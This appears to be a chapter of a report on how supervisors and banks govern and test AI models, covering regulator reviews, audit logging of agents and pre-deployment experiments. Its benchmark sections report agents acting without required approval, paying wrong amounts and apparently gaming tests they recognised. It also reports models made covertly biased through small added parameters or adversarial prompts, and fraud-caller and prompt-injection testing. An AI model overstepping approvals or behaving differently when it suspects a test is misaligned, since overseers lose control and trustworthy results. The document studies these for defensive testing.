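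### The PRA's 2025 review

In 2025 the PRA reviewed how firms govern AI and machine-learning models under SS1/23. The Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the PRA presented the results to 21 firms that October, in two sessions for chief risk officers. The slides (Bank of England, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable*, 2025) cover seven topics, but the PRA clearly tied only two, tiering and monitoring, to what it had seen at firms. On the rest it mostly gave advice and general warnings. It didn't mention generative AI or agents, so the review concerns the kind of AI that should fit MRM most easily.

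The PRA found firms whose model inventories contradicted their tiering policies. In its example, the policy rates every AI model as at least medium complexity, but the inventory lists AI models as low complexity. Firms may validate a model less thoroughly than the policy requires if they rate it too low.

Anyone with both documents could find this mismatch in an afternoon by sorting the inventory by technique, even with no knowledge of AI. The cause might be carelessness, or it might be that a lower rating saves work, an incentive that heads of model risk acknowledged at Oliver Wyman's roundtable. If firms make this mistake with machine-learning models, their records for chatbots and agents are unlikely to be better.

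The PRA also warned that models that look minor individually can be important together. Suppose a bank uses the same machine-learning method in 12 countries, each with £300 million of lending, and its top tier starts at £1 billion. No single model reaches the top tier, but an error in the method would affect £3.6 billion of lending. The inventory would show this only if it recorded each model's method, and the PRA found that some entries were inaccurate or missing.

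The PRA warned more generally that developers often test a model on clean data and then use it where data is messy or where fraudsters try to fool it, so the test results overstate how well it will perform. Holding back part of the sample for testing doesn't help if the whole sample differs from the people the model will serve, as CC-014's validators noticed with the price-comparison website. The PRA also warned that SHAP and similar explanation methods can mislead when a model's inputs are correlated, and advised firms to consider a simpler model where AI brings only a small gain.

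Firms often said that they monitor higher-tier models more frequently, but their policies mostly set no numerical limits. Without a limit, a monitoring report can show that a model has got worse without anyone having to act. The PRA added that checking every six months may be too slow for a model that recalibrates itself, adjusting its own settings as new data arrives.

The PRA named no firms and didn't say how many had each problem, so the tiering mismatch could have affected a few firms or many. Supervisors also tend to look where they expect trouble, so their reviews are a poor guide to the average firm. The PRA checked whether firms complied with their own policies and with SS1/23. It reported no losses or wrongly treated customers from the problems it found, and a model in the wrong tier may still work well.

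### How a model leaves its limits between reviews

A hypothetical fraud model shows why six months can be too long. The model blocks suspicious card payments and recalibrates every week on the latest frauds. When it blocks a genuine payment, some customers use another card instead of complaining. The payment is then recorded as fraud in the bank's data, so each recalibration makes the model slightly more likely to block payments.

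The validators approved the model when it blocked 0.60 per cent of genuine payments, and set a limit of 1.00 per cent. Bank policy treats a single recalibration as material, and requires re-validation, if it moves this rate by more than 0.10 percentage points. Each weekly recalibration adds 0.03 percentage points.

| Week | What happens | Genuine payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Validators approve the model | 0.60% |
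| 1 | The first recalibration is too small to count as material | 0.63% |
| 4 | The changes now add up to more than 0.10 points, but no policy requires anyone to add them up | 0.72% |
| 14 | The model passes its limit | 1.02% |
| 26 | Staff carry out the six-month check | 1.38% |

By the time of the check, the model has been over its limit for 12 weeks. If customers make 1.4 million genuine payments a week, it has blocked about 31,000 more than the limit allows. Everyone has followed the policy, because the check was on schedule and no single change was material.

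The PRA suggested tracking small changes cumulatively, which would have led to a re-validation in week 4, ten weeks before the breach. It also suggested numerical triggers for re-validation, and one set at 0.80 per cent would have gone off in week 7. More frequent monitoring without a trigger would have helped less, because a check every four weeks would not have found the breach until week 16. Staff would, however, have seen the rate climbing before then.

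Some models deteriorate too abruptly for re-validation to help. For these, the PRA suggested fallback models approved in advance, challenger models (alternatives to compare with the one in use) and, in extreme cases, kill switches. The approved fallback is probably the most useful of these for the fraud model. Switching the model off without a replacement would let fraudulent payments through, whereas falling back to the version from week 0 would still stop most fraud. A kill switch is more useful for a chatbot, because the bank can send customers to its staff instead.

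The bank could also turn off automatic recalibration and approve each update separately. It would then respond more slowly to new kinds of fraud, and a fast response is usually the reason for letting the model update itself.

The PRA overstated one point when it attributed deterioration to poor testing during development. CC-014 got worse because a rival lender closed its card business, which no test before launch could have revealed. Better testing would reduce the need for monitoring but not remove it.

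American supervisors, by contrast, have eased expectations about timing for small banks. The OCC confirmed that community banks need not validate their models every year, and that examiners won't criticise a bank solely for how often it validates if its approach suits its risks, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. This is compatible with the PRA's view, since a small bank with a fixed scorecard gains little from monthly checks, while a model that changes weekly needs checking more than once a year.

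### Reviews in Singapore and the euro area

In mid-2024, two years before it issued its guidelines of October 2026, MAS reviewed banks' AI practices, including those for generative AI. MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) reports the findings. According to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* (2024), the good practices MAS observed included updating risk functions' existing policies and setting up forums in which several departments oversee AI together. The title of MAS's paper suggests that MAS still treated AI as a matter of model risk.

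The 2025 draft guidelines cover several topics from MAS's 2024 review, including the inventory, materiality assessment, monitoring and change control. The review has only about one page on third-party AI, out of nearly fifty. That part has probably become outdated fastest, since firms in the 2026 British survey bought more than half of their highly material systems from third parties.

The MAS review sets out good practices, so it is useful to a bank that wants ideas, but it is weak evidence about the state of the industry. Such a list doesn't show how many banks lacked the practices or whether the banks that had them suffered fewer failures.

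The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops in 2025 with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. It found that the banks mostly governed AI in one of two ways, either by writing it into their existing policies and risk management or by creating dedicated committees, units and policies. The ECB added that the effectiveness of these functions "is yet to be measured".

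Most of the 13 banks had built their credit and fraud models themselves, although cloud companies hosted the models. Validators at these banks should therefore have access to the developers' documentation, which validators at a bank that rents a language model do not. The ECB warned against generalising to the whole sector because the sample was small and the information high-level. Banks also choose what to present in a workshop, so this evidence is more like the Bank of England's roundtables than an inspection of files.

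The ECB said in a February 2026 speech that AI increasingly affects operational, conduct, compliance and strategic risk, so it is no longer only about model risk in a narrow sense. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the ECB was also holding workshops on how banks use generative AI, and at least one bank took the attention as a signal to be cautious.

### What American examiners ask

Federal agencies left generative AI and agents out of SR 26-2, but within two months they were asking banks about AI in routine examinations. According to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), a summary of a June Reuters report, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners asked whether an AI system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, and whether the bank could shut it down. They also asked whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's own governance and security standards,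 and what the bank would do if the AI failed.

Anand and colleagues reported that by October, three federal regulators were asking whether banks use models developed in China, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious disruption.

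Validators usually answer few of these questions. A validation report might show that the refund agent pays 99.9 per cent of refunds correctly, but it might not show which customer files the agent can open, how quickly an employee can stop it, or whose computers it runs on. The bank's technology, security and purchasing departments hold most of that information. A bank that sends its agents only to the model risk team for approval could pass its own review and still struggle to answer the examiner's questions.

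Both press reports rely on unnamed sources, and the June questions were reportedly meant only to deepen regulators' understanding. The reports are evidence of examiners' concerns, not their findings. Formal findings may also become a less useful measure of banks' controls, because in August the OCC and FDIC raised the threshold for issuing matters requiring attention. The number of these criticisms could fall even if controls stay the same.

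State supervisors have been more open about their questions. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) released examination material for state-chartered banks and state-licensed non-bank firms, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The material includes questions, documents that examiners may request and risk tiers they may use, Pape reported. It also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

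A bank that tells a state examiner it uses no AI may still have to produce its lists of software, vendors and approved tools, and its records of recent platform changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026). The bank could be wrong because a vendor added AI in a routine update or because staff are using tools it never approved. Asking for these records is sensible because, unlike asking only for an AI inventory, it doesn't depend on the bank having classified its own systems correctly.

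Insurance supervisors rely more on what firms tell them. The NAIC's draft evaluation tool uses each insurer's own judgment of which of its AI systems are high-risk, although regulators may ask how the insurer reached it. Twelve states began testing the tool in March 2026. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, others sent it out as a separate questionnaire, and each could change the questions, according to the NAIC's minutes. This flexibility suits a pilot but will make the answers hard to compare between states. The regulators want to see validation procedures and change histories, and to know whether the insurer can audit and explain an AI-generated outcome, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*.

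### What internal audit can test

Internal auditors are at a bank all year and can look at much more of its records than examiners, who visit from time to time and see a small part. For each control, the auditors ask whether it would work if everyone followed it, and then whether people did follow it.

Auditors can check the inventory the same way the state examiners do. They start from records that the AI team doesn't keep, such as AI vendors' invoices and logs of traffic to language model services, and look for unlisted systems. They can then compare each inventory entry with the tiering policy, which would expose the mismatch the PRA found.

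Testing a control on transactions traditionally means taking a sample. Suppose the refund agent needs an employee's approval for any refund above $200. The auditors pick 60 such refunds at random and find an approval for every one. If 5 per cent of all these refunds lacked approval, the chance of finding none in the sample would be

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

The auditors can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent lack approval. That may be good enough for a team of clerks, but an agent that handles 4,000 complaints a day could still pay out a lot of money without approval.

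An agent is easier to audit than a person in one respect, because it can log everything it does. Instead of testing a sample, the auditors can match every payment in the bank's ledger to an entry in the agent's log and to an approval where one was necessary. They can also search for payments that get around the rule, such as two $150 refunds to the same customer on the same day.

A logged approval shows that somebody clicked, and the timestamps give a rough idea of how carefully they looked. An employee who released 240 refunds in an hour spent an average of 15 seconds on each, when the bank had assumed two minutes.

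### Reconstructing what an agent did

When a refund goes wrong, auditors need to work out what happened. They can't simply run the agent again, because its output may vary and the vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model. The agent therefore has to leave the evidence behind as it works:

| Record | Why the auditors need it |
|---|---|
| The customer's message and attachments, exactly as the agent received them | An attacker may have hidden instructions in them |
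| The versions of the language model, the bank's instructions, the tools and the guardrails | Any of these may have changed since |
| Every use of a tool, with what the agent sent and what came back | The same search may give a different result later |
| The user account the agent worked under, and its permissions | If the agent shares an employee's login, nobody can tell their actions apart |
| Guardrail results and human approvals, with names and times | The control may have failed, or someone may have overruled it |
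| The reference number of the payment | It links the log to the bank's ledger |

Suppose the agent refunds a customer $180 and does so again two days later. The log shows that the agent searched for earlier refunds before issuing the second one, but the search system was overloaded and returned an empty list instead of an error message. The bank needs to repair the search system, and a better language model might have made the same mistake. Without the recorded result, the auditors would probably have blamed the model, because the first refund appeared when they repeated the search.

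The bank should store the log where the agent can't alter it. At 20 steps for each of 4,000 complaints a day, the agent adds 80,000 entries daily, far more than anyone could read. Auditors would use software to pick out unusual cases and read only those in full.

IBM's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) calls for banks to be able to audit an agent's reasoning as well as its decisions. IBM, which sells AI software, argues that agents work too fast for people to review every action, so people should design and enforce limits on what agents can do. The argument about speed is sound, but a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached a decision. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Auditors can use the written reasoning to find leads, but they should base their conclusions on what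 the agent received, which tools it used and what it changed.

### What a bank can audit at a vendor

All these records concern the bank's own part of the system. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the agencies told banks in SR 26-2 to validate vendors' models themselves or through an outside party, monitor them and document any customisation. The guidance doesn't cover language models, but banks can take the same steps with them. The refund agent's customisation includes the bank's instructions, the documents the bank supplies and the tools it connects. The bank's auditors can inspect all of these without the vendor's help.

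A bank's access to information at a vendor depends mainly on their contract. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to secure rights of access, inspection and audit from technology vendors that support critical or important functions. Elsewhere, large banks may be able to negotiate these rights, but small ones usually can't. In the United States, the OCC proposed guidance on third-party risk in September 2026 (OCC, *2026 Bulletins*, 2026).

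Vendors often offer a report by an independent accountant instead of letting each customer inspect them. The report can show that the vendor restricts access to customers' data, keeps backups and records changes to its software. But the accountant doesn't know the bank's products, and so doesn't normally test whether the language model explains, for example, an early-repayment fee correctly. A bank would therefore be wrong to file the report as evidence that the model has been validated.

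Audit rights also tend to end with the company that signed the contract. A bank might buy its chatbot from a small software firm, which rents a language model from a developer, which uses another company's data centres. The bank can ask the software firm to pass its requirements down the chain, but the firm may have little influence over a much larger developer. Many banks will find it difficult to answer federal examiners' question about subcontractors.

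Even full access to the developer would not let auditors trace an individual answer back through the model's weights.

A bank can still detect some changes that the vendor hasn't announced. Suppose it sends the model the same 500 test questions every night, and the model normally answers about 480 correctly. If the answers vary independently, chance will usually move the total by no more than about nine. A score of 455 would be a good reason to suspend the chatbot or switch to a fallback, although the bank would still have to ask the vendor what had changed.

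## Experiments on testing AI before deployment

Many of the tests banks can run on AI before launch measure something narrower than they seem to. Explanation methods often rank a model's inputs in the wrong order, and a language model can pass a consistency test by giving the same wrong answer every time. Tests of agents are more informative when they check what the agent did to the accounts as well as what it wrote. But even 30,000 tests without a failure can't rule out regular failures once the system is in use.

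### Explanation methods against a known answer

Validators use explanation methods to find out which inputs most affect a machine-learning model's predictions. Most of these methods vary the inputs and record how the prediction changes.

SHAP splits a single prediction among the model's inputs. A credit model with only two inputs, card utilisation and past arrears, might predict a 4 per cent chance of default on average and 10 per cent for one applicant. SHAP fixes utilisation at the applicant's value, fills in arrears from other customers and averages the predictions, which gives 6 per cent. With only arrears fixed, the average is 7 per cent. Utilisation therefore adds 2 points if it is fixed first (from 4 to 6) and 3 points if it is fixed second (from 7 to 10), and SHAP assigns it the average, 2.5 points. Arrears get 3.5 points, so the two inputs together account for the whole 6-point gap.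 With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible combination, or a sample of them.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. A partial dependence plot describes the model as a whole. To draw one for income, an analyst sets every customer's income to $20,000, averages the predictions, and repeats this at $30,000, $40,000 and so on. Permutation importance shuffles one input among the customers and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

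All four methods treat the inputs as independent, which they rarely are. A large loan usually has a large monthly repayment, but a method that changes one and not the other may run the model on a $300,000 loan with a repayment of $90 a month. The training data contained no such customer, so the model's prediction is close to arbitrary, but the method still includes it in its results.

To measure the damage, a tester needs data for which the right answer is known. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, generated two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, so the weights gave the true order of importance. The inputs were independent in one data set and mildly correlated in the other, where the median correlation between two inputs, ignoring sign, was about 0.20. They trained a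 linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each data set. They then applied the four explanation methods, compared the resulting rankings with the true order, and repeated the exercise 500 times.

They scored each ranking of the top ten inputs with Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. With independent inputs, every method scored close to 1. With correlated inputs, the median score was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs scored below zero. A ranking that swapped the first and seventh of ten inputs and got the rest right would score 0.56. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while inputs with little or no importance moved up.

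This supports the PRA's warning to firms about correlated inputs. However, Cickovic and Serafino, who review models at the Bank of England but wrote in their own names, judged the explanations against the process that generated the data, not against the fitted models. If a random forest learned to use repayment as a stand-in for loan amount, an explanation that ranked repayment first would describe the forest correctly but still count as an error. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using SHAP to learn what causes defaults than against using it to tell a declined applicant what the model relied on.

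*Deep learning model fragility implications for financial stability regulation*, a 2023 paper from the Bank of England and University College London, found that neural networks with similar predictions could have different explanations, even when they differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A bank that retrains such a model might decline the same applicant but give a different reason. Simpler, readable models in the study had similar accuracy and stable explanations.

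Versions of SHAP that allow for correlation exist, but Cickovic and Serafino consider them impractical for routine use because one needs an estimate of how all the inputs vary together and another needs a map of what causes what. They suggest explaining groups of related inputs instead, or testing how predictions respond to planned "what if" changes. To check whether SHAP works with the correlations in a bank's own data, a validator could repeat their experiment on that data by keeping the real inputs, generating an artificial outcome from chosen weights, and counting how often SHAP recovers those weights.

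### Building a test for a language model

The loan chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up passages in the bank's documents and writes an answer from them. It has no list of inputs to rank. In *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe how a bank could test such a system.

Software converts each passage in the documents into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar passages into topics, and draws passages from every topic. A language model then writes questions that those passages should answer, from simple factual questions to ones that need two passages to answer. Grouping the passages keeps small topics from being missed. If the bank had 400 passages on interest rates and 12 on what happens to a loan when the borrower dies, a plain random sample of 50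 would have about a one-in-five chance of missing all 12.

The bank's documents answer every question written this way, but real customers also ask about things the documents don't cover. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore add questions outside the chatbot's scope, where a good response admits that the chatbot can't answer. They also add spelling mistakes, slang, and adversarial inputs that contain false or contradictory information. For example, a customer might claim that an employee has already waived the early-repayment fee and ask the chatbot to confirm it. Transcripts of past calls would probably be a better source of such questions than a language model.

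Next, the bank has to score the answers. For each sentence in an answer, software finds the most similar sentence in the source passages. The average similarity shows how well the documents support the answer overall, and the lowest shows whether any one sentence lacks support. Similarity is a crude measure of truth, since "the fee is 1 per cent" and "the fee is 2 per cent" look almost the same, so Sudjianto and colleagues also use a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Separate scores measure whether the answer is complete and addresses the question.

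These scores mean little until the bank has compared them with human judgement. First, people grade a sample of answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and a statistical model learns to convert each machine score into the probability that a person would accept the answer. The bank then uses a fresh batch of human grades to set a cut-off, a method called conformal prediction, and rules out any grade whose probability falls below it. With a cut-off of 30 per cent, an answer that has a 90 per cent chance of being acceptable has only a 10 per cent chance of being unacceptable, so that grade is ruled out and software can record the answer as acceptable. If the chance of being acceptable is 60 per cent, both grades remain possible and the answer goes to a person. The bank can choose how often the remaining grades should include the one a person would give, but that rate holds only if new answers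 resemble those in the batch.

Sudjianto and colleagues advised banks against having one language model grade another, because the two may make the same mistakes and nobody can fully explain the grader's reasoning. Testers still do it because human graders are slow and expensive. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, recommend a correction. Suppose a language model grades 1,000 answers and passes 94 per cent. People then grade a random 100 of those answers and pass 88, whereas the model passed 95 of the same 100. The model's pass rate is therefore about 7 points too high, and the corrected rate is 87 per cent. The margin of error is still about 5 points either way, compared with a little over 6 for the 100 human grades alone, so a biased grader saves less human work than one might expect from 1,000 grades.

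Ali and colleagues also report a pilot at a large international bank, in which two models drafted sections of credit memos from company filings and other documents. Before seeing the results, the bank had set a minimum for each measure and a stricter target for wider use:

| Measure | Minimum | Target | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that the text actually uses | Over 65% | Over 70% | 88% | 76% |
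| Sentences the sources don't support | Under 10% | Under 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Credit-policy points correctly picked up | Over 75% | Over 80% | 80% | 95% |

The model with fewer unsupported sentences missed more policy points, so an overall accuracy score would have hidden a choice that the credit department should make. The error rate also depends on whether it is counted by sentence or by section. If a section has 60 sentences and each has a 1.6 per cent chance of lacking support, about 62 per cent of sections contain at least one unsupported sentence. The figures are weak evidence, because the pilot didn't record how many items people graded, and the graders sometimes knew which text came from a machine. Writing the thresholds down first was still useful, because it exposed a plan in another part of the pilot to have the model grade its own fabricated statements.

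Most of this testing fits into an ordinary validation report. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) puts prompt design and fairness under conceptual soundness, and factual errors and unsuitable language under outcomes analysis. A bank that organized its tests this way would be adapting its model risk management to AI.

### Repeating an answer

Auditors want the same input to give the same output. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) measured how often this happened when five models did three tasks: answering questions from banks' annual filings, writing short client messages in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. The study ran each combination of model, task and setting 16 times. When the temperature, which controls random variation, is set to zero, a model should always choose the most likely next piece of text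 and so repeat its output exactly.

Two small models each gave identical answers across repeated runs on every task. On the filings, Llama 3.3 gave identical answers 75 per cent of the time, Mistral Medium 56 per cent, and the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, 12.5 per cent. One cause of the variation is that a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly change the arithmetic. A bank that rents a model can't control how many other customers are using it.

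Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use small models for regulated work, but their results are not enough to support this. They tested only one model of the largest size, and 16 identical answers out of 16 are compatible with a true rate of identical answers as low as 81 per cent. They also counted any difference in wording as a failure, although two differently worded answers can both be correct. Khatchadourian and Franco work at IBM, which makes one of the two models that scored perfectly. Most importantly, they measured repeatability, not correctness, as they acknowledge.

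A follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), found that models often reached the same decision through different steps. It ran two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times on each of 100 invented cases, half of them suspicious-transaction alerts and half errors in financial data. On average, 94 to 95 per cent of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45 to 52 per cent followed the most common sequence of tool calls, inputs and results. The second figure can't fall below 33 per cent, because at least one of the three runs always follows the most common sequence, so the paths varied more than it suggests.

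Some of that variation is harmless, such as a differently worded note, but some may not be. In one case, two Sonnet runs searched past records and found a summary of 50 earlier cases, while a third searched with a slightly different phrase and found nothing. All three escalated the problem to a person, so a tester who looked only at the decisions would have missed the difference.

Khatchadourian also tested two automated gates, which decide whether a banking agent may make a change to an account. Each gate judged 108 situations three times, and written rules determined the right verdicts. One gate's verdicts were consistent 98.7 per cent of the time but followed the rules only 54.5 per cent of the time. The other gate's verdicts were consistent 93.1 per cent of the time and followed the rules 82.6 per cent of the time. The more consistent gate never approved a forbidden action, but it allowed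 a third of the actions with missing evidence and blocked over a third of the actions the rules permitted.

Checking that repeated runs are consistent can't reveal gaps in their logs either. When Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the log of each run, the logs still matched perfectly. Comparing them with a second record, written as each tool finished, revealed every deletion. For payments, the bank's ledger can serve as that second record.

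### Paired loan applications

To test for discrimination, researchers send a model two applications that differ only in the applicant's race, or in something that signals it. Bowen, Stein and colleagues did this with real mortgage applications in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), varying the stated race and the credit score. The models they tested recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. With GPT-4, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher for the same approval rate and about 30 points higher for the same interest rate, according to National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*. An instruction to avoid bias greatly reduced the gap.

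GPT-4 is long out of date, but the finding held for a while in later models. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), by the same team, found disparities in several generations of models, including when only a name or location hinted at race. Simple changes to the instructions again reduced them. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also found disparities but cautions against relying on instructions alone.

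*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Bank of England staff writing in their own names, gives a reason for that caution. They gave Gemma 3, an open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The decisions showed no bias, but inside the model the difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer. When they amplified this difference and added it back at certain layers, they flipped nearly all the decisions they were trying to change. The effect was much stronger in one direction than in the other, and the stronger direction was the opposite one in a second model, Qwen 2.5.

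Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied the average difference by as much as 40, so this part of the experiment doesn't show that an applicant's name affects ordinary decisions. Their other tests matter more to a bank. An attacking language model found prompts that biased the decisions without openly calling for bias. Tripathy and Buckmann also made the model consistently biased by adding fewer than 6,000 trainable parameters to a single layer, leaving its roughly 12 billion original parameters unchanged. A clean audit therefore covers only the prompt and model version that the bank tested. A bank that rents a closed model can't look inside it, but it can repeat the audit whenever it edits the prompt.

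Suppose a bank runs a paired audit on 2,000 matched pairs of applicants, one Black and one white, and the model's two decisions differ in 60 pairs. It refuses only the Black applicant in 42 of them and only the white applicant in 18. If the differences were random, they should split about evenly, and the probability of a split this uneven would be about 3 in 1,000. The gap in approval rates is only 1.2 percentage points, which the bank could easily miss if it compared two unmatched groups.

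### Testing what agents do

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can change records as well as give answers, so a test has to cover both. *FinVault* (2026) criticises earlier safety tests for replying to an agent's actions with scripted responses. It instead gives agents working databases to alter, so a tester can check the consequences.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) used the same approach to test four recent models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. In half the tasks, a simulated colleague supplied information, changed instructions and approved payments. The table shows the results for those 25 tasks. The last column covers nine of them that required approval and counts only the attempts in which the agent carried out the action.

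| Model | Attempts fully completed | Tasks completed on all eight attempts | Attempts that broke the approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 2 of 25 | 11 of 61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 5 of 25 | 13 of 63 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 1 of 25 | 17 of 64 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 0 of 25 | 0 of 67 |

A bank that chose by completion rate would pick Opus, which acted without proper approval in 18 per cent of the attempts that count. Grok never did so, but it was the least dependable, completing 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none every time. A single trial of each task would have missed this inconsistency. The last column also mixes serious breaches with minor ones, so a bank should weigh each breach by the harm it could do. In one attempt Gemini transferred $51,800 when it had authority for $43,650, while five of Sol's breaches were payments $20.47 below the approved amount.

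Many of the other errors would pass a check on totals. In one task, where a customer's returned payments carried fees, the agents deducted the fees from the credit and then charged them again in 27 of 32 attempts. In another, Gemini and Grok nearly always paid three business partners a total of exactly $40,000 but gave one of them $165 too much. In the 25 tasks without a simulated colleague, agents reached the right main decision in 574 attempts but failed to carry it out fully in 173 of them, and a validator who graded only the recommendation would have missed those failures.

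Rupawalla's results depend on 50 invented tasks, some written with help from the models under test. GPT-6.1 Sol graded every attempt, including its own, although a second grader, Opus, agreed with it on about 98 per cent of the overall results. Grok played the simulated colleague throughout, which may have helped its own results. In early runs, some agents seemed to respond to the test itself. Gemini split one credit into two because it assumed a grader wanted to see two deposits, and another agent described an email as probably planted. Nagaraj and Lee warned about this behaviour. Rupawalla removed the most obvious clues, but a bank's own test bench may be just as easy to recognise.

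*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) set a harder test by having a language model play fraudulent callers in 107 cases. Often each request looked acceptable by itself. For example, a caller mentions that the money in an account belongs to someone else's payroll, then asks for an ordinary transfer between the caller's own accounts. The four agents tested, mostly cheaper models, responded safely in 49.5 to 64.5 per cent of cases. They did worst with money mules, who move criminals' money through their own accounts. No agent handled more than two of the nine money-mule cases safely.

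Those scores came from tests in which the agent's search returned the right policy documents. When the best agent had to find them among 698 documents, its score fell from 64.5 to 51 per cent, so a bank should test an agent with the search system it will use in practice. The results are preliminary because Pai and Xian ran each case only once and relied on a language model to grade the transcripts. The tests also included no honest customers, so they didn't measure how many a cautious agent would turn away.

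Extra controls can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In Khatchadourian's experiment, a banking agent completed 121 of 260 attempts without a gate, 81 of 263 with one gate and 70 of 263 with the other. The software automatically blocked about a quarter of the proposed actions before they reached the gate's model, because the case history was too long for a size limit. The experiment doesn't show how many of the blocked actions would have done harm. Banks should test the agent and its guardrails together, since validators who tested the gate only on short examples would have missed the size limit.

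Good presentation can also hide weak controls. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment banking work, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best scores of any model on two measures, but these were 63 per cent for client readiness and 46 per cent for compliance with risk rules. Newer models have overtaken it, though a polished document can still mislead a reviewer.

### No failures in 30,000 tests

Suppose the loan chatbot gets through 30,000 independent test conversations without a serious error. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>30,000</sup>. The bank can look for the highest rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of it:

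$$(1-p)^{30{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{30{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The bank can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A chatbot with 20,000 conversations a day could still fail up to about 100 times in 50 days, or one million conversations. It could also have no failures in that time, and the test can't show which is more likely.

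The bound depends on assumptions that a real test seldom meets in full:

| Test | Highest failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 independent conversations, graded perfectly | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| The same, but the grader misses a fifth of failures | 1 in 8,000 | 125 |
| The same as the first, but one failure turns up | 1 in 6,300 | 158 |
| 300 questions reworded 100 times each, where all versions of a question pass or fail together | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

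The last row is the extreme case, but it is the one to worry about because a language model can reword a question 100 times in seconds. The number of different situations matters much more than the number of conversations. Small samples provide even weaker evidence. Grok made 67 attempts without an approval breach, but its true breach rate could still be about 4 per cent, even if the attempts were independent, and they came from only nine tasks.

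An overall failure rate can also hide failures that affect a vulnerable group. If 1 per cent of customers ask about falling behind on payments, a random sample of 30,000 conversations includes about 300 of theirs, enough to show only that the failure rate on that subject is at most 1 in 100. To show that it is at most 1 in 1,000, the bank needs 3,000 tests on that subject alone. These figures do not apply to deliberate attacks.

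Showing through testing alone that failures are rare takes a lot of work. At three minutes each, people would need 1,500 hours to grade 30,000 conversations, and showing that the failure rate is below 1 in a million would take 3 million conversations. For ordinary measures, such as the share of citations that are correct, a few hundred items are often enough. Ali and colleagues calculate that 196 items will measure a rate near 85 per cent to within 5 percentage points. For rare and serious failures, a bank usually does better to limit the damage, for instance by giving the chatbot approved wording for fees or capping the agent's refunds.

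### After launch and after an update

If testing can miss a failure rate of up to 1 in 10,000 conversations, the bank has to keep looking for failures once customers are using the chatbot. Random checks alone are slow. At that rate, staff who read 2,000 random conversations a week would take five weeks on average to find the first failure, and by then the chatbot would have failed about 70 times. The bank also needs to search where failures are more likely, such as complaints, reversed payments, and answers that the source documents barely support. This targeted search finds more failures but can't measure how common they are, so the bank still needs the random sample.

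A vendor's update to the model weakens all the pre-launch evidence, because the 30,000 clean conversations came from a different model. Ali and colleagues would re-test after any change to the model, the prompts, the search system, the tools, the guardrails or the people who review the output. The principle is right, but a bank that edits its prompt every week can't repeat the full test each time. It could run a short set of tests for high-consequence failures after every edit, and the full set after a new model or a new permission.

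The bank should put the same questions to the old and new versions and change nothing else. Say the old version fails 60 of 3,000 questions and the new one fails 45. The new version is better on average, but it may have fixed 45 of the old failures and introduced 30 new ones. If 20 of those 30 concern early-repayment fees, the bank should hold back the update or route those questions to staff. It should compare grades rather than wording, because if it compared wording, a model like GPT-OSS-120B would seem to have changed every night. The bank should also include the paired loan applications, the fraudulent callers and the approval tests in the set, because an update that improves accuracy could worsen any of those results.

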